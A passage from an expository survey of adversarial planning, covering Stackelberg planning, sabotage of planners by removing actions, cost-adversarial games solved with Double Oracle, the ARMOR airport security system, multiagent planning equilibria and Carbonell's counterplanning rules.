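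Their search stores sets of leader states as binary decision diagrams, the data structure Jensen and colleagues used, and works through them in order of increasing leader cost. It records the highest follower cost found so far. Later states have an equal or higher leader cost, so they matter only if they raise the follower cost above the recorded value. The follower's planner can therefore stop as soon as it finds a plan with a cost at or below that value.

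The new search also reuses plans. In one example, a car drives from I through A to G at a cost of 5, and the only road on this route that the leader can block is the one from A to G. The plan therefore works in every state where that road is open, and the search can dismiss them all at once. Blocking the road costs the leader 1 and raises the driver's cost to 16. For a cost of 3, the leader can walk to G and block both roads into it, which leaves the driver with no plan.

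The table shows how many tasks each search solved in its best configuration.

| Benchmarks | Tasks | Older search | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older set | 1,987 | 681 | 652 |
| New set | 1,059 | 681 | 826 |
| New set, partial goals allowed | 1,064 | 540 | 726 |

The older search is still slightly ahead on the older set. The last row is for a variant that addresses a weakness of the original definition. If the driver has several deliveries to make and the leader cuts off one address, the follower's cost becomes infinite, even though it could still make the others. The variant instead adds a penalty of 10,000 to the follower's cost for each goal it misses, which distinguishes partial from complete failure, as Bui and Jamroga's partial credit for cargo does. In another example from Torralba and colleagues, the original frontier jumped from 21 to no plan at a leader cost of 1. With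 penalties, the second entry became 10,017, for one missed goal and 17 units of driving, and the frontier continued up to 20,024.

Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* that Stackelberg planning is no harder in general than ordinary planning. They considered whether the leader can make the follower's goal unreachable, and whether it can push the follower's cost to a given level within a given budget. Both questions are PSPACE-complete, like the corresponding questions about ordinary planning. This means roughly that they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

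Ordinary and Stackelberg planning differ in complexity if both sides can only use short plans, with a length polynomial in the size of the task. Ordinary planning is then NP-complete, because we can check a short plan by running through it. Checking a short leader plan is harder, because we have to rule out every short answer by the follower. Behnke and Steinmetz show that this problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class one level above NP. So unless NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ are equal, any compact translation of Stackelberg tasks into ordinary planning makes some plans exponentially longer. The difference persists in very simple tasks. If every action has a single effect and only requires facts to be true, a program can decide in polynomial time whether an ordinary plan exists, but deciding whether the leader can block the goal is NP-complete.

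The earlier searches begin by writing out every concrete version of every action, which takes too long for models of the web with tens of thousands of objects. *Lifted Stackelberg Planning* (Sauer, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2023) introduced algorithms that work on the general action descriptions as far as possible. These outperformed the earlier algorithms on tasks with many objects.

The leader does not have to be an enemy. Behnke and Steinmetz describe how Pham and Torralba used Stackelberg planning to check shortcuts called meta-operators, each standing for a sequence of ordinary actions. The leader looks for a situation where the shortcut should work but the follower cannot carry it out. If it finds none, the shortcut is safe to use.

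### Defending a computer network

Penetration testers attack a network with the owner's permission to find out how a real attacker might get in. Planning programs can simulate this. An action may exploit a flaw in a program on some machine. Its preconditions are that the attacker can reach the machine and that the machine runs the program, and its effect is that the attacker controls the machine and can reach others from it. In the Stackelberg version, the defender is the leader. It closes ports or installs patches, at a cost, and the attacker then plans against the resulting network.

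Some exploits work only part of the time. Speicher and colleagues set the cost of an exploit with success probability $p$ to $-\log p$. Adding these costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. For example, an attacker would choose a two-step attack with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, which costs $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, over a direct attack with probability 0.3, which costs about 1.20.

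This model understates the chance of success for an attacker who can try again. If the two attacks are independent and the attacker tries the direct one after the other has failed, the chance of getting in is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.58$, compared with 0.4 on the frontier. Speicher and colleagues adapted an earlier model whose solutions were policies that react to failures, but they gave up such policies to get an ordinary planning problem.

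*Formally Reasoning about the Cost and Efficacy of Securing the Email Infrastructure* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to the email of whole countries. In its model, a defending country pays for security measures, and an attacking country or alliance then reads as much of the defender's email as it can. The attacker controls servers on its own territory and can intercept traffic that passes through it. The study covers 45 combinations of attacker and defender.

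The attacker's score is the share of communication between users that it can read, estimated from the providers' market shares. In Germany, GMX had 26.2% of users and T-Online 11.8%, so email from GMX users to T-Online users counts for about 3% of the total. In this model, without new measures, the Five Eyes alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could read 45.43% of German email.

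The best defence depended heavily on one cost estimate. Providers could refuse to send an email unless the connection is encrypted and the receiving server proves its identity. The direct cost is only about $4,000 per provider, but some messages would no longer arrive and users might leave. Speicher and colleagues tried a pessimistic estimate that a provider would lose 73% of its users and an optimistic estimate that it would lose 0.36%. Under the pessimistic estimate, no strategy on the frontier included this measure, and the best defence was to move servers out of the attacker's reach, for up to $15 million. Under the optimistic estimate, enforcing encryption was the main measure for any budget up to $25,000. They call these cost figures highly speculative, so the frontiers are more useful for finding out which estimates matter than for choosing which defences to buy.

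After some preparation, most of the email tasks took less than a minute to solve, and the largest took about 16 minutes. The program was this fast because it first discarded every part of the internet that could not affect the result, and because the attacker in the model never loses access it has gained, which makes the attacker's planning problem much easier.

The attack rules are another weak point. Dax and Künnemann (2021), in *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries*, compared the email study's rules with formal descriptions of the underlying internet protocols and found two flaws. Künnemann was also an author of the email study. After fixing the flaws, they proved that the rules cover every attack in a standard model of the protocols, which assumes perfect encryption. They could not prove the converse, that every attack in the rules is possible, because the available tools did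 not support that kind of proof. Rules that overstate the attacker's abilities can lead the defender to spend its budget in the wrong place.

Suppose the leader's model in the three-route example is missing a rule, so it omits a fourth route with a cost of 5. The leader makes three cuts and expects the robot to have no plan, but the robot takes the fourth route and arrives at a cost of 5. Two cuts would have had the same effect, so the last two entries of the frontier are false.

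### Removing actions from the planner's task

*Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar kind of sabotage in the language of computer security. Its adversary tries to raise the cost of the plan, or leave no plan at all, by removing up to ten concrete actions from the planner's input. One such action is unloading a particular package from a particular plane at a particular airport. Adversaries differ in when they act and what they know.

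| When it acts | What it knows |
|---|---|
| During execution | Current state, goal, the planner's heuristic and its next state |
| During execution | Current state, goal and the planner's heuristic |
| During execution | Current state and goal |
| Before planning | Initial state, goal and the planner's heuristic |
| Before planning | Initial state and goal |

A heuristic here is the estimate of the remaining distance that guides the planner's search. An adversary that doesn't know the planner's heuristic uses its own.

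The obvious way to find the most harmful removal is to take each action in the best plan, remove it and plan again. This takes $p + 1$ planner runs for a plan with $p$ actions, and the number of runs grows like $p^k$ for $k$ removals. Vie and colleagues also prove that finding the best $k$ removals is NP-hard. They start from a known hard problem, that of finding the $k$ roads whose loss most lengthens the shortest path between two towns. Each town becomes a fact, and each road becomes an action that deletes one town's fact and adds the next town's, so removing an action is the same as removing a road. The three separate routes were easy because no two shared a road.

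Vie and colleagues therefore use an approximation called the window heuristic. The adversary prepares by generating many small random tasks and finding the most harmful removal in each by brute force. It saves each removal with its immediate surroundings, which are called the window. In a maze, the window is a square of 3 by 3 cells with the new wall in the middle. In other tasks, it is a chain of four states linked by three actions, and the adversary removes the last action. The adversary treats two windows as equal if it can turn one into the other by rotating the maze or renaming the objects, and it can discard windows that turn up too rarely. When it faces a large task, it looks for a saved window near the states the planner is likely to visit and makes the saved removal there.

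In mazes of 15 by 15 cells, the best-informed adversary lengthened the path or left no path in 66.9% of cases by placing one wall, and in 82.7% by placing two. The planner was D* Lite, a path-finding program that replans when its surroundings change. The average path grew by 2.48 steps with one wall and by 4.62 with two. Vie and colleagues count each wall as one removed action, although a wall removes every move into its cell, up to four.

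Knowing more about the planner hardly helped the adversary. Without access to the heuristic or the next state, it still succeeded in 60.4% of cases with one wall and 82.8% with two, according to the paper's main results, although another passage gives 56.5% and 79.0%. Keeping the heuristic secret would therefore protect a robot very little. Vie and colleagues did not compare their walls with randomly placed ones, so we cannot tell how much of the success is due to the window heuristic and how much to the mazes.

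The experiments on attacks before planning used Fast Downward, a widely used general planner, on tasks from planning competitions. In some domains, removing three of more than 500 actions made 70% of the tasks unsolvable. The table shows how often removing up to four actions succeeded, counting a higher plan cost as a success too.

| Domain | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Airport | 100% |
| Openstacks | 100% |
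| Floortile | 95% |
| Barman | 86% |
| Hiking | 75% |
| Tetris | 71% |
| Data-network | 42% |

These percentages seem to come from small sets of tasks. The Tetris figure is 70.59%, or 12 out of 17, so a single task would change it by about six points. The order of the domains is more informative. Vie and colleagues found that tasks with several independent goals, as in Data-network, were harder to disrupt because the planner could keep most of its plan and repair only one part.

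In the same domain, six removals lowered the average cost by 7. This could not happen with an optimal planner, because removing actions never lowers the minimum plan cost. Fast Downward was running in a mode that accepts suboptimal plans, and the removals sometimes led it to a better plan that it had previously missed.

### Why this is close to a leader's move

In the attack before planning, Vie and colleagues assume that the planner has to find a plan "taking these changes into account", and they note that a real adversary would have to prevent the removed actions. The planner's model therefore matches the world after the sabotage, although the term perturbed input suggests that someone has tampered with the planner's files.

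We can write this attack as a Stackelberg task. For every action $a$ of the planner, we add a fact enabled-$a$ to the initial state and to the preconditions of $a$, and we give the leader an action that costs 1 and deletes enabled-$a$. The planner's cost after the best $k$ removals is then exactly the follower's cost on the frontier for a leader with a budget of $k$. The window heuristic finds good leader moves quickly but doesn't guarantee that they are the best.

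In the attack during execution, the adversary waits until the robot is on its way and then blocks the next cell, so the robot may have to go back. This adversary also acts in the world, but too late for the planner to account for its move from the start.

### Three readings of a cut road

Suppose the lowest-cost route has two steps that cost 1 each, with a junction between them, and the routes that cost 4 and 9 are unchanged. The robot's map is its model.

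| Situation | In the world | On the map | What the robot does | Cost | Cost with a correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and known | second step closed | closed | takes the middle route | 4 | 4 |
| Cut and discovered on arrival | second step closed | open | walks to the junction and back, then takes the middle route | 6 | 4 |
| Open but listed as closed | second step open | closed | takes the middle route | 4 | 2 |

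In the first situation, the opponent has made the trip harder and the robot has done as well as anyone could. A second easy route would help, but a better map would not. In the second, the robot loses 2 because of the cut and another 2 because it did not know about the cut. In the third, nobody has damaged the road, and the whole loss comes from the false map.

The frontier gives a maximum cost of 4 for one cut. In the second situation the cost is 6, because that bound only holds if the robot sees every cut before it leaves. Each hidden cut can add to the cost. If the middle route consists of two steps that cost 2 each, and the robot discovers a cut at the second step of both routes, its total cost is 2 + 4 + 9 = 15, compared with 9 on the frontier.

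We can't tell from a cost of 6 whether the map was wrong, because the cost is the same if the map was correct in the morning and the adversary closed the road when the robot reached the junction. In that case, a more accurate map would not have helped, but a model that listed the adversary's possible moves might have. If the robot knows that the second step will be closed with probability $q$ when it gets there, it can compare the low-cost route's expected cost of $2 + 4q$ with the middle route's certain cost of 4. It should try the low-cost route if $q$ is below 1/2, and take the middle route if the opponent is certain to close the road.

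Vie and colleagues removed the actions, ran the planner again and compared the costs. Their competition results fit both the first situation, where the actions are impossible in the world, and the third, where they are only missing from the file, because the comparison comes out the same in both. The difference matters most when the planner reports that no plan exists, which is right in the first situation and wrong in the third.

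Their examples of such attacks also mix the two. An attacker who overloads a server in a data centre uses up its capacity, so a planner that moves work to other machines is responding to a real change. An attacker who alters a chemical plant's inventory database makes materials appear to the planner to be missing. Vie and colleagues also mention the performance artist Simon Weckert, who carried 99 phones along an almost empty street. Mapping software registered them as a traffic jam and sent drivers elsewhere. Like the misleading military moves that Kott and Ownby discuss, his walk was a real act that made only the map wrong.

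The second and third situations also differ in how likely the robot is to notice the error. If the map wrongly lists a road as open, the robot discovers the mistake as soon as it reaches the barrier, but it never tries a road wrongly listed as closed, so that mistake goes unnoticed. It arrives every day at a cost of 4, exactly as its plan predicted, and has no evidence that the trip could cost 2.

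## Randomised plans against an opponent who chooses the costs

A robber can hide beside any of several roads. He leaves them all open but raises the cost of one, and the driver finds out which only when it is too late to turn back. This makes a robber harder to plan around than a cut road, which the driver notices at the barrier or sooner.

Horčík, Torralba and colleagues (2022) study cost-adversarial planning games in *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games*. Each game starts with an ordinary planning task in which every action has a base cost. The planner chooses a complete plan $\pi$. Without seeing the plan, the opponent chooses one of a finite list of cost functions. The chosen function $g$ adds to the cost of some actions. The planner's total cost is $c(\pi) + g(\pi)$, where $c(\pi)$ is the plan's base cost, and the opponent gains $g(\pi)$.

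The opponent only picks from a list, unlike the leader in Stackelberg planning, who carries out a sequence of actions that the follower then sees. The planner can't see this pick, so its best strategy may be to choose at random among whole plans, as the planner in the five-state game chose at random among single moves.

### A robber on one of two roads

In the smallest example from Horčík and colleagues, three routes lead to the goal, with base costs of 1, 5 and 53. The robber can wait on the first or second route, but not the third, and takes 100 if the planner comes that way. The table shows the planner's total cost.

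| | Robber on first route | Robber on second route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner takes first route | 101 | 1 |
| Planner takes second route | 5 | 105 |
| Planner takes third route | 53 | 53 |

If the planner had to settle on a single route, the third would have the lowest worst-case cost. But suppose it takes the first route with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. Its expected cost is

$$101p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 96p$$

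if the robber waits on the first route, and

$$p + 105(1-p) = 105 - 104p$$

if he waits on the second. As $p$ grows, the first cost rises and the second falls, so the worst case is lowest where they are equal. That happens at $p = 1/2$, where both are 53. At $p = 0.6$ the robber could wait on the first route and raise the planner's expected cost to 62.6.

Now suppose the robber waits on the first route with probability $q$. The first route then costs the planner $1 + 100q$ on average, and the second costs $105 - 100q$. The robber wants the lower of these costs to be as high as possible, so he also makes the two costs equal, with $q = 0.52$. Both routes then cost 53 on average. If he chose each route with equal probability, the planner could take the first route at an average cost of 51.

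These two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. The planner splits evenly even though the first route has a lower base cost, because the robber gains 100 on either route and cares only about how likely he is to meet the planner. If the planner favoured one route, the robber would wait there. The robber waits on the first route slightly more often, which makes its expected loss from robbery 4 units higher than the second route's and cancels its 4-unit advantage in base cost.

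The third route costs exactly as much as the mix. If it cost 52, the planner should always take it, and if it cost 54, never. At 53, the planner can take it with any probability, as long as it splits the rest evenly between the other two. The robber, however, gains 50 on average from the even split and nothing from a planner who always takes the third route. Horčík and colleagues write that the robber's strategy can be arbitrary when the planner always takes the third route, but this is a mistake. If he always waited on the first route, the planner could switch to the second at a cost of 5, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. He has to keep to his probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 even though he gains nothing.

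### Almost zero-sum games

The two sides' payoffs in the robber game add up to $-c(\pi)$ instead of zero, because the planner also spends fuel and time that the robber doesn't receive. This sum depends on the planner's choice but not on the robber's, and Horčík and colleagues call games with this property almost zero-sum.

We can convert such a game into a zero-sum game by pretending that the robber receives the planner's total cost, $c(\pi) + g(\pi)$, instead of only his loot. The additional amount is the same wherever he waits, so it doesn't change which hiding place is best for him, and the new game has exactly the same equilibria as the old one.

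The conversion matters because zero-sum games are easier to analyse and solve than games in general. All their equilibria give the planner the same expected cost, so it doesn't have to guess which one the opponent is playing. The planner's equilibrium strategy is also its minimax strategy. If the full table of costs is small enough to write down, linear programming finds the solution in time polynomial in the size of the table.

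### Double Oracle

For most planning tasks, the table is too large to write down. In a square grid of 10 by 10 locations, 48,620 shortest paths lead from one corner to the opposite one, and each would need its own row. The Double Oracle algorithm avoids this by starting with a small game and adding only useful plans and cost functions. An "oracle" is a program that computes one side's best response to a given mix by the other side.

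1. Start with one plan and one cost function.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the plans and cost functions found so far. This gives a mix for each side.
3. Find the planner's best plan against the opponent's mix, among all possible plans. Its cost is a lower bound on the value of the full game, because the opponent can hold the planner to at least that much.
4. Find the opponent's best cost function against the planner's mix. The resulting cost is an upper bound, because the planner can keep its cost down to that much.
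5. If the two bounds are equal, or close enough, stop. Otherwise add both best responses to the small game and go back to step 2.

An ordinary optimal planner can do step 3 unchanged, because the opponent's mix reduces to a single cost function in which each action costs its base cost plus the average extra charge. Against the robber's equilibrium mix, for instance, the first route costs 1 + 52 and the second 5 + 48. For step 4, the program tries every cost function on the list.

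If the algorithm starts with the first route and the robber's first hiding place, it solves the example in three rounds.

| Round | Routes in the small game | Hiding places | Planner's choice | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | first | 5 | 101 |
| 2 | first, second | first | second | 5 | 105 |
| 3 | first, second | first, second | half and half | 53 | 53 |

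In round 2 the planner moves to the second route, and the robber's best response is to follow it there. The planner has a reason to randomise only after the program has added this response. The program never has to add the third route to the small game.

The algorithm dates from 2003, when McMahan, Gordon and Blum used it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that must cross a room while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. The robot's cost is the time it spends in view. If the opponent has few options, a simpler version with an oracle only for the planner is enough. But two sensors in 100 possible places give 4,950 combinations, and with that many options a second oracle, for the opponent, helps. McMahan and colleagues report that their algorithms were at least ten times as fast as solving one large linear program.

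They also state an assumption that the robber example shares: the planner cannot observe the opponent's choice in time to react to it. This holds if the robot cannot detect the sensors, or if it has already lost by the time it detects one. Otherwise, the computed plans are wasteful, because they never have the robot check whether a path is under observation before taking it. Allowing such checks would turn the task into a partially observable decision problem, which is much harder to solve.

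### The ranger and the poacher

Horčík and colleagues apply the method to a national park with nine locations. Each day a poacher lays one snare in the park, and a ranger patrols a round trip of at most seven moves from the base. The ranger removes the snare if the patrol passes it. Otherwise the ranger's cost is the distance travelled plus the poacher's expected gain, where an animal is worth 10,000.

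So that an ordinary planner can solve this problem, they split the plan into two phases. The planner first routes the ranger around the park and back to the base, then ticks off every location on a list. Ticking off a visited location costs nothing, while ticking off an unvisited one costs the probability that the snare is there times the expected loss if it is. The lowest-cost plan gives the best patrol against the poacher's current mix.

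If an undiscovered snare always catches an animal, the poacher nearly always uses one of the two locations farthest from the base. The ranger picks at random between two patrols that together cover the whole park, and saves half the animals on average.

The other version is less symmetrical because an undiscovered snare catches an animal 70% of the time at location 6 and 30% of the time elsewhere. The poacher lays only 13% of his snares at location 6, compared with 28% or 29% at each of three other locations, and this smaller share offsets the larger possible loss there. Multiplying each share by the possible loss gives the ranger an expected loss of 917 for skipping location 6 and between 828 and 861 for skipping one of the other three, so no location is clearly worth giving up for another.

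The ranger chooses randomly among four patrols, with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.17, at an expected cost of 1,926. Horčík and colleagues put the poacher's gain at 1,633, or one animal in about 16% of attempts. That seems slightly too low, because it would leave 293 units for travel. The longest road on their map is 40 units, so seven moves cannot exceed 280. If only the patrol with probability 0.25 skips location 6, the poacher's gain is a quarter of 7,000, or 1,750, which leaves a more plausible 176 for travel.

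They tested the algorithm on 90 patrol tasks and 100 adapted from planning competitions, with 30 minutes for each task and 4 GB of memory for the planner. The table shows the results with the best of three search heuristics.

| Domain | What the opponent chooses | Tasks | Planner found at least one plan | Game solved | Average rounds | Average plans in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | where to lay the snare | 90 | 90 | 85 | 18.2 | 5.4 |
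| Transport | a road, for one truck | 30 | 14 | 13 | 11.8 | 5.2 |
| Transport | a road, for all trucks | 30 | 14 | 13 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Data-network | a script on one server | 20 | 12 | 3 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| Visitall | certain moves | 20 | 16 | 11 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

Horčík and colleagues conclude that if the planner can solve the underlying task, the algorithm usually solves the game too. This was true in patrol and transport, but in Data-network the algorithm solved the game for only a quarter of the tasks the planner could solve. One reason may be that planning gets harder each round. As the opponent's mix grows, nearly every action gets a different cost, and this variety can slow down optimal planners.

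Randomising does not always help. If every plan must include a particular action and the opponent can raise its cost, he will do so every time, and the planner cannot avoid the higher cost. Randomising was also unnecessary in some of the patrol tasks, where a single patrol covered the whole map and left the poacher no chance.

### Why the planner can announce its mix

Suppose the planner in the robber example announces that it will toss a fair coin to choose between the first two routes. If the robber waits on the first, the planner's cost is 101 or 5 with equal probability, which averages 53. If he waits on the second, the cost is 1 or 105, which also averages 53. Knowing the strategy therefore doesn't help the robber unless he can also see how the coin fell, as he can in the five-state game.

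The same holds in every cost-adversarial planning game, because the planner's equilibrium strategy is its minimax strategy. So it makes no difference to the planner whether the opponent has watched it for months or knows nothing about it.

In games further from zero-sum, an announcement can even help. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives the following example. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's, and both want high numbers.

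| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives it 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays c, and the leader gets 1. But if the leader can commit to playing a and b with equal probability, c and d are equally good for the follower. By convention the follower picks d, which the leader prefers. This is reasonable because the leader could make d strictly better for the follower by playing b slightly more often. The leader then gets 2.5 on average.

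This is a Stackelberg game in which the follower sees the leader's mixed strategy but not the move drawn from it. It describes a police force that guards a few of many possible targets. An attacker can study the patrols for weeks and learn how often they visit each place, but not where they will be tomorrow.

But the police may not know whether anyone is watching. In the example, a follower who has seen nothing and plays c would reduce the leader's payoff from the mix to 0.5, less than the leader would get by playing a. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in an important class of security games, the defender's best strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous moves, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. The proof requires that any part of a possible patrol schedule also be a possible schedule. Guards who each cover a single target meet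 this condition, but air marshals who have to fly out and back may not. The result can also fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once, and in computer experiments with such attackers it failed fairly often.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such a strategy. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport since August 2007 and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs since that November. The police are the leader, and the followers are several types of attacker, each with its own aims and probability of turning up. For each type, experts estimated what a successful or failed attack on each target would be worth to the police and to the attacker. These payoffs are not opposites, since an attacker may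 value the publicity even if the police catch him.

ARMOR uses these numbers to compute the best mix of schedules to commit to, then draws each schedule at random from that mix. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where A and B lead to valuable targets and C does not. ARMOR might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. The police can override a schedule when they have specific intelligence, but the program warns them if the change conflicts with the mix, because frequent overrides would bring back the patterns ARMOR is meant to remove.

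In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule earned a higher expected reward than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. However, the comparison uses the same payoffs and perfectly calculating attackers that ARMOR assumes, so it shows the benefit of weighting the targets only if those assumptions hold.

Evidence from outside the model is weaker. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ARMOR, list seven stops at its checkpoints in January 2009 in which police found firearms (*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, 2010). They take this as a sign that the checkpoints catch potential attackers at a high rate. But nobody knows how many weapons got through, or whether any of these drivers planned an attack. Senior police officers praised the system, but Pita and colleagues concede that its use at the airport was not a controlled experiment.

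A comparison with earlier years would not show whether ARMOR works either. Before ARMOR, the police kept one checkpoint in place all day and rotated through the locations in a fixed order. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day and, with a larger budget, ran several at once, so any improvement could come from the extra checkpoints. The most important effect may also be invisible, since attackers who gave up leave no record. The evidence does support the modest claim that ARMOR is better than a fixed rotation, which an attacker could learn by noting the checkpoint's location each day.

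### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR assumes that attackers know the police's mix exactly and respond to it perfectly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't behave as such models predict.

In a zero-sum or almost zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes are no threat to the planner. Its expected cost against the robber is at most 53 however he chooses his hiding place, and only 3 if he stays at home. But the planner may miss a chance to exploit his mistakes. In other games, an opponent's mistake can hurt the leader as well. In Korzhyk and colleagues' example, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5 when the follower plays c.

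In one of several replies to the criticism, Taylor and colleagues dropped the assumption that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. The police's expected payoff hardly changed when the simulated attackers broke ties at random or in the way that was worst for the police. This tests only the mildest kind of deviation, since those attackers still chose one of their best options.

A stronger test used human volunteers, who tried to steal gold guarded by pirates in a game modelled on an attack on one of the airport's terminals. They earned money according to their success. The experimenters varied the payoffs and how much the volunteers could learn about the defence, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's strategies beat uniformly random ones in every condition, often by a large margin. However, uniform randomisation is a weak baseline, and volunteers in a laboratory may not think like terrorists.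 Newer strategies designed to exploit human errors did even better against some of the volunteers.

Another option is to model the opponent's errors. Horčík and colleagues mention that earlier work on poaching used a quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often but not always, and fitted its parameters to data from human subjects. Their own model assumes a perfectly rational poacher. A plan based on a model fitted to people's choices can save more animals if people keep choosing the same way, but it gives up the minimax guarantee, which holds whatever the poacher does.

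Wrong payoffs may be a bigger problem than irrational attackers. Pita and colleagues claim that ARMOR's schedules are optimal only if the payoffs, which come from interviews with experts, are accurate. When Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the strategy stayed the same for one and three checkpoints and changed slightly for two. This is reassuring about errors in the overall scale of the losses, but less so about an error in the value of a single target, which could shift guards from one place to another.

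### When the other planner is not an enemy

The robber gains only when the planner loses, but often the other agent simply has its own aim. *A Formalization of Equilibria for Multiagent Planning* (Bowling, Jensen and Veloso, 2002) shows how much depends on what that aim is. In its example, player A has the ball on a small football pitch and wants to carry it into either of two goal squares. Player B stands in the way, and A loses the ball if it runs into B. The rules and A's aim are the same in every row of the table.

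| What B wants | A good plan for A | What the plan guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, B moves at random | Wait until B has wandered out of the way, then go | A scores eventually |
| The same as A | Wait while B steps aside, then go | A scores within three steps |
| To stop A | Move or wait at random until B is not in front, then go | A may score |
| A goal in the southern square only | Go south, then into the goal | A scores in a fixed number of steps |

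The plan for a teammate would fail against an opponent, who would never step aside. It would also fail in the last row, where both players would wait forever.

Bowling and colleagues grade a plan by what it guarantees each agent, from a possibility of success to reaching the goal and staying there. A set of plans is an equilibrium if no agent can get a better grade by changing only its own plan. Suppose two robots want to go through the same door, and neither gets through if both try at once. If one goes first while the other waits and then follows, both get the top grade. There are two such equilibria, one for each order, and the robots need some way to agree on one. In a third equilibrium, each robot keeps choosing at random between going and waiting, though both would be better off taking turns.

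This definition covers friends, enemies and everything in between, but it is hard to use. Checking it directly requires comparing an enormous number of plans, and Bowling and colleagues believe that some tasks have no equilibrium. It also ignores costs, so it does not distinguish a cost of 53 from a cost of 105.

The agents in *Planning Games* (Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, 2009) are even less like the robber. They are selfish but willing to cooperate if it benefits them. Brafman and colleagues explicitly contrast this work with "fully adversarial settings", although Horčík and colleagues cite it as a form of adversarial planning.

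In a coalition-planning game, each agent has its own goal, a reward for reaching it and costs for its actions. Suppose a courier needs a locked door opened, and the porter who has the key needs a parcel carried through it. Each values its own goal at 10. The courier's work costs 4 and the porter's costs 1, so if they work together the courier gains 6 and the porter gains 9, while neither gains anything alone. Their joint plan is stable, meaning no group of agents could switch to its own plan and all be better off. Brafman and colleagues prove that a stable plan always exists if the network of agents who affect one another has no cycles. Their algorithm finds one in polynomial time if each agent's own part is simple enough.

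Their auction-planning games do include competition. Groups of agents bid for a contract that only one group can win, and the winners share the reward. In one version, the winning group is paid what the job would have cost the cheapest group formed from the remaining agents. The group with the lowest cost does not always earn the most. In one example, a group with a cost of 3 would receive 5, while a group with a cost of 4 would receive 7 because it includes agents its strongest rivals would need. Rivals compete by offering a cheaper plan or attracting better partners, but unlike the robber, they do not raise the cost of each other's actions.

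### A missing hiding place

If the planner's model leaves out the robber's second hiding place, the real robber can still use it. In the model, the first route costs 101, the second 5 and the third 53, so the planner always takes the second and expects a cost of 5. The robber waits there, and the planner's actual cost is 105. With the correct model, the planner could have kept its expected cost to 53.

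Double Oracle does not detect the error. With the full list, the upper bound rose to 105 in round 2, when the robber followed the planner to the second route. With the shortened list, he cannot respond that way, so both bounds are 5 and the algorithm stops with a plan that is provably optimal for the shortened list.

The opposite mistake is less dangerous because the planner's guarantee still holds. If the model lists both hiding places but the robber can only use the first, a planner that splits its trips evenly has an average cost of 53 when it could have had a cost of 5.

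The missing hiding place may also do no harm at first. If the robber keeps to 0.52 and 0.48, he meets the planner on 48% of its trips, so its average cost is 5 + 48 = 53, the same as with the correct mix. The planner's costs rise only when he notices that it always takes the same route. He then takes 100 every time instead of 50 on average, which would also give him a good reason to delete the line himself. The planner could even tell him its route, since its model puts the cost at 5 wherever he hides and so gives it no reason for secrecy.

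## Blocking a rival whose goal must be guessed

The robber only had to know the roads to choose a hiding place, not where the driver was going. But someone who wants to stop a rival from reaching a goal usually has to know the goal. Police following a suspect across a city, for example, may have enough officers for only one checkpoint and not know whether he is heading for the airport or the train station. In Stackelberg planning, the leader knows the follower's goal and finishes acting before the follower starts. Here, both sides act at the same time, and the blocker can learn the goal only by watching the rival.

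### Rules for getting in the way

Carbonell (1979) collected rules for such conflicts in *The Counterplanning Process*. Planning researchers still call them counterplanning, the title of a later journal article, *Counterplanning* (1981). Obstructive counterplanning means stopping someone else from reaching a goal, and constructive counterplanning means pursuing your own goal while someone tries to stop you.

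In Carbonell's example, a prison guard who knows the prisoner's escape plan blocks it. If he does not know it, he asks himself what he would do in the prisoner's place, and may decide to keep the keys out of reach. If no plan occurs to him, he takes a general precaution, such as pointing a gun at the prisoner. The prisoner can look for the guard's motive and offer a bribe, or threaten something the guard values more than his job.

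About forty rules covered most of the conflicts Carbonell considered. Each lists conditions and suggests an action. Several have a "trick option", in which one side only pretends to act. For instance, John and Bill are competing for Mary's attention at a party. John goes next door, phones the host and says that Bill's house is on fire, so Bill rushes home. Carbonell built the rules into POLITICS, a program that answered questions about international conflicts. The program could infer that an action would make an outcome more or less likely, but not how likely the outcome was in absolute terms, and its suggestions were not guaranteed to work.

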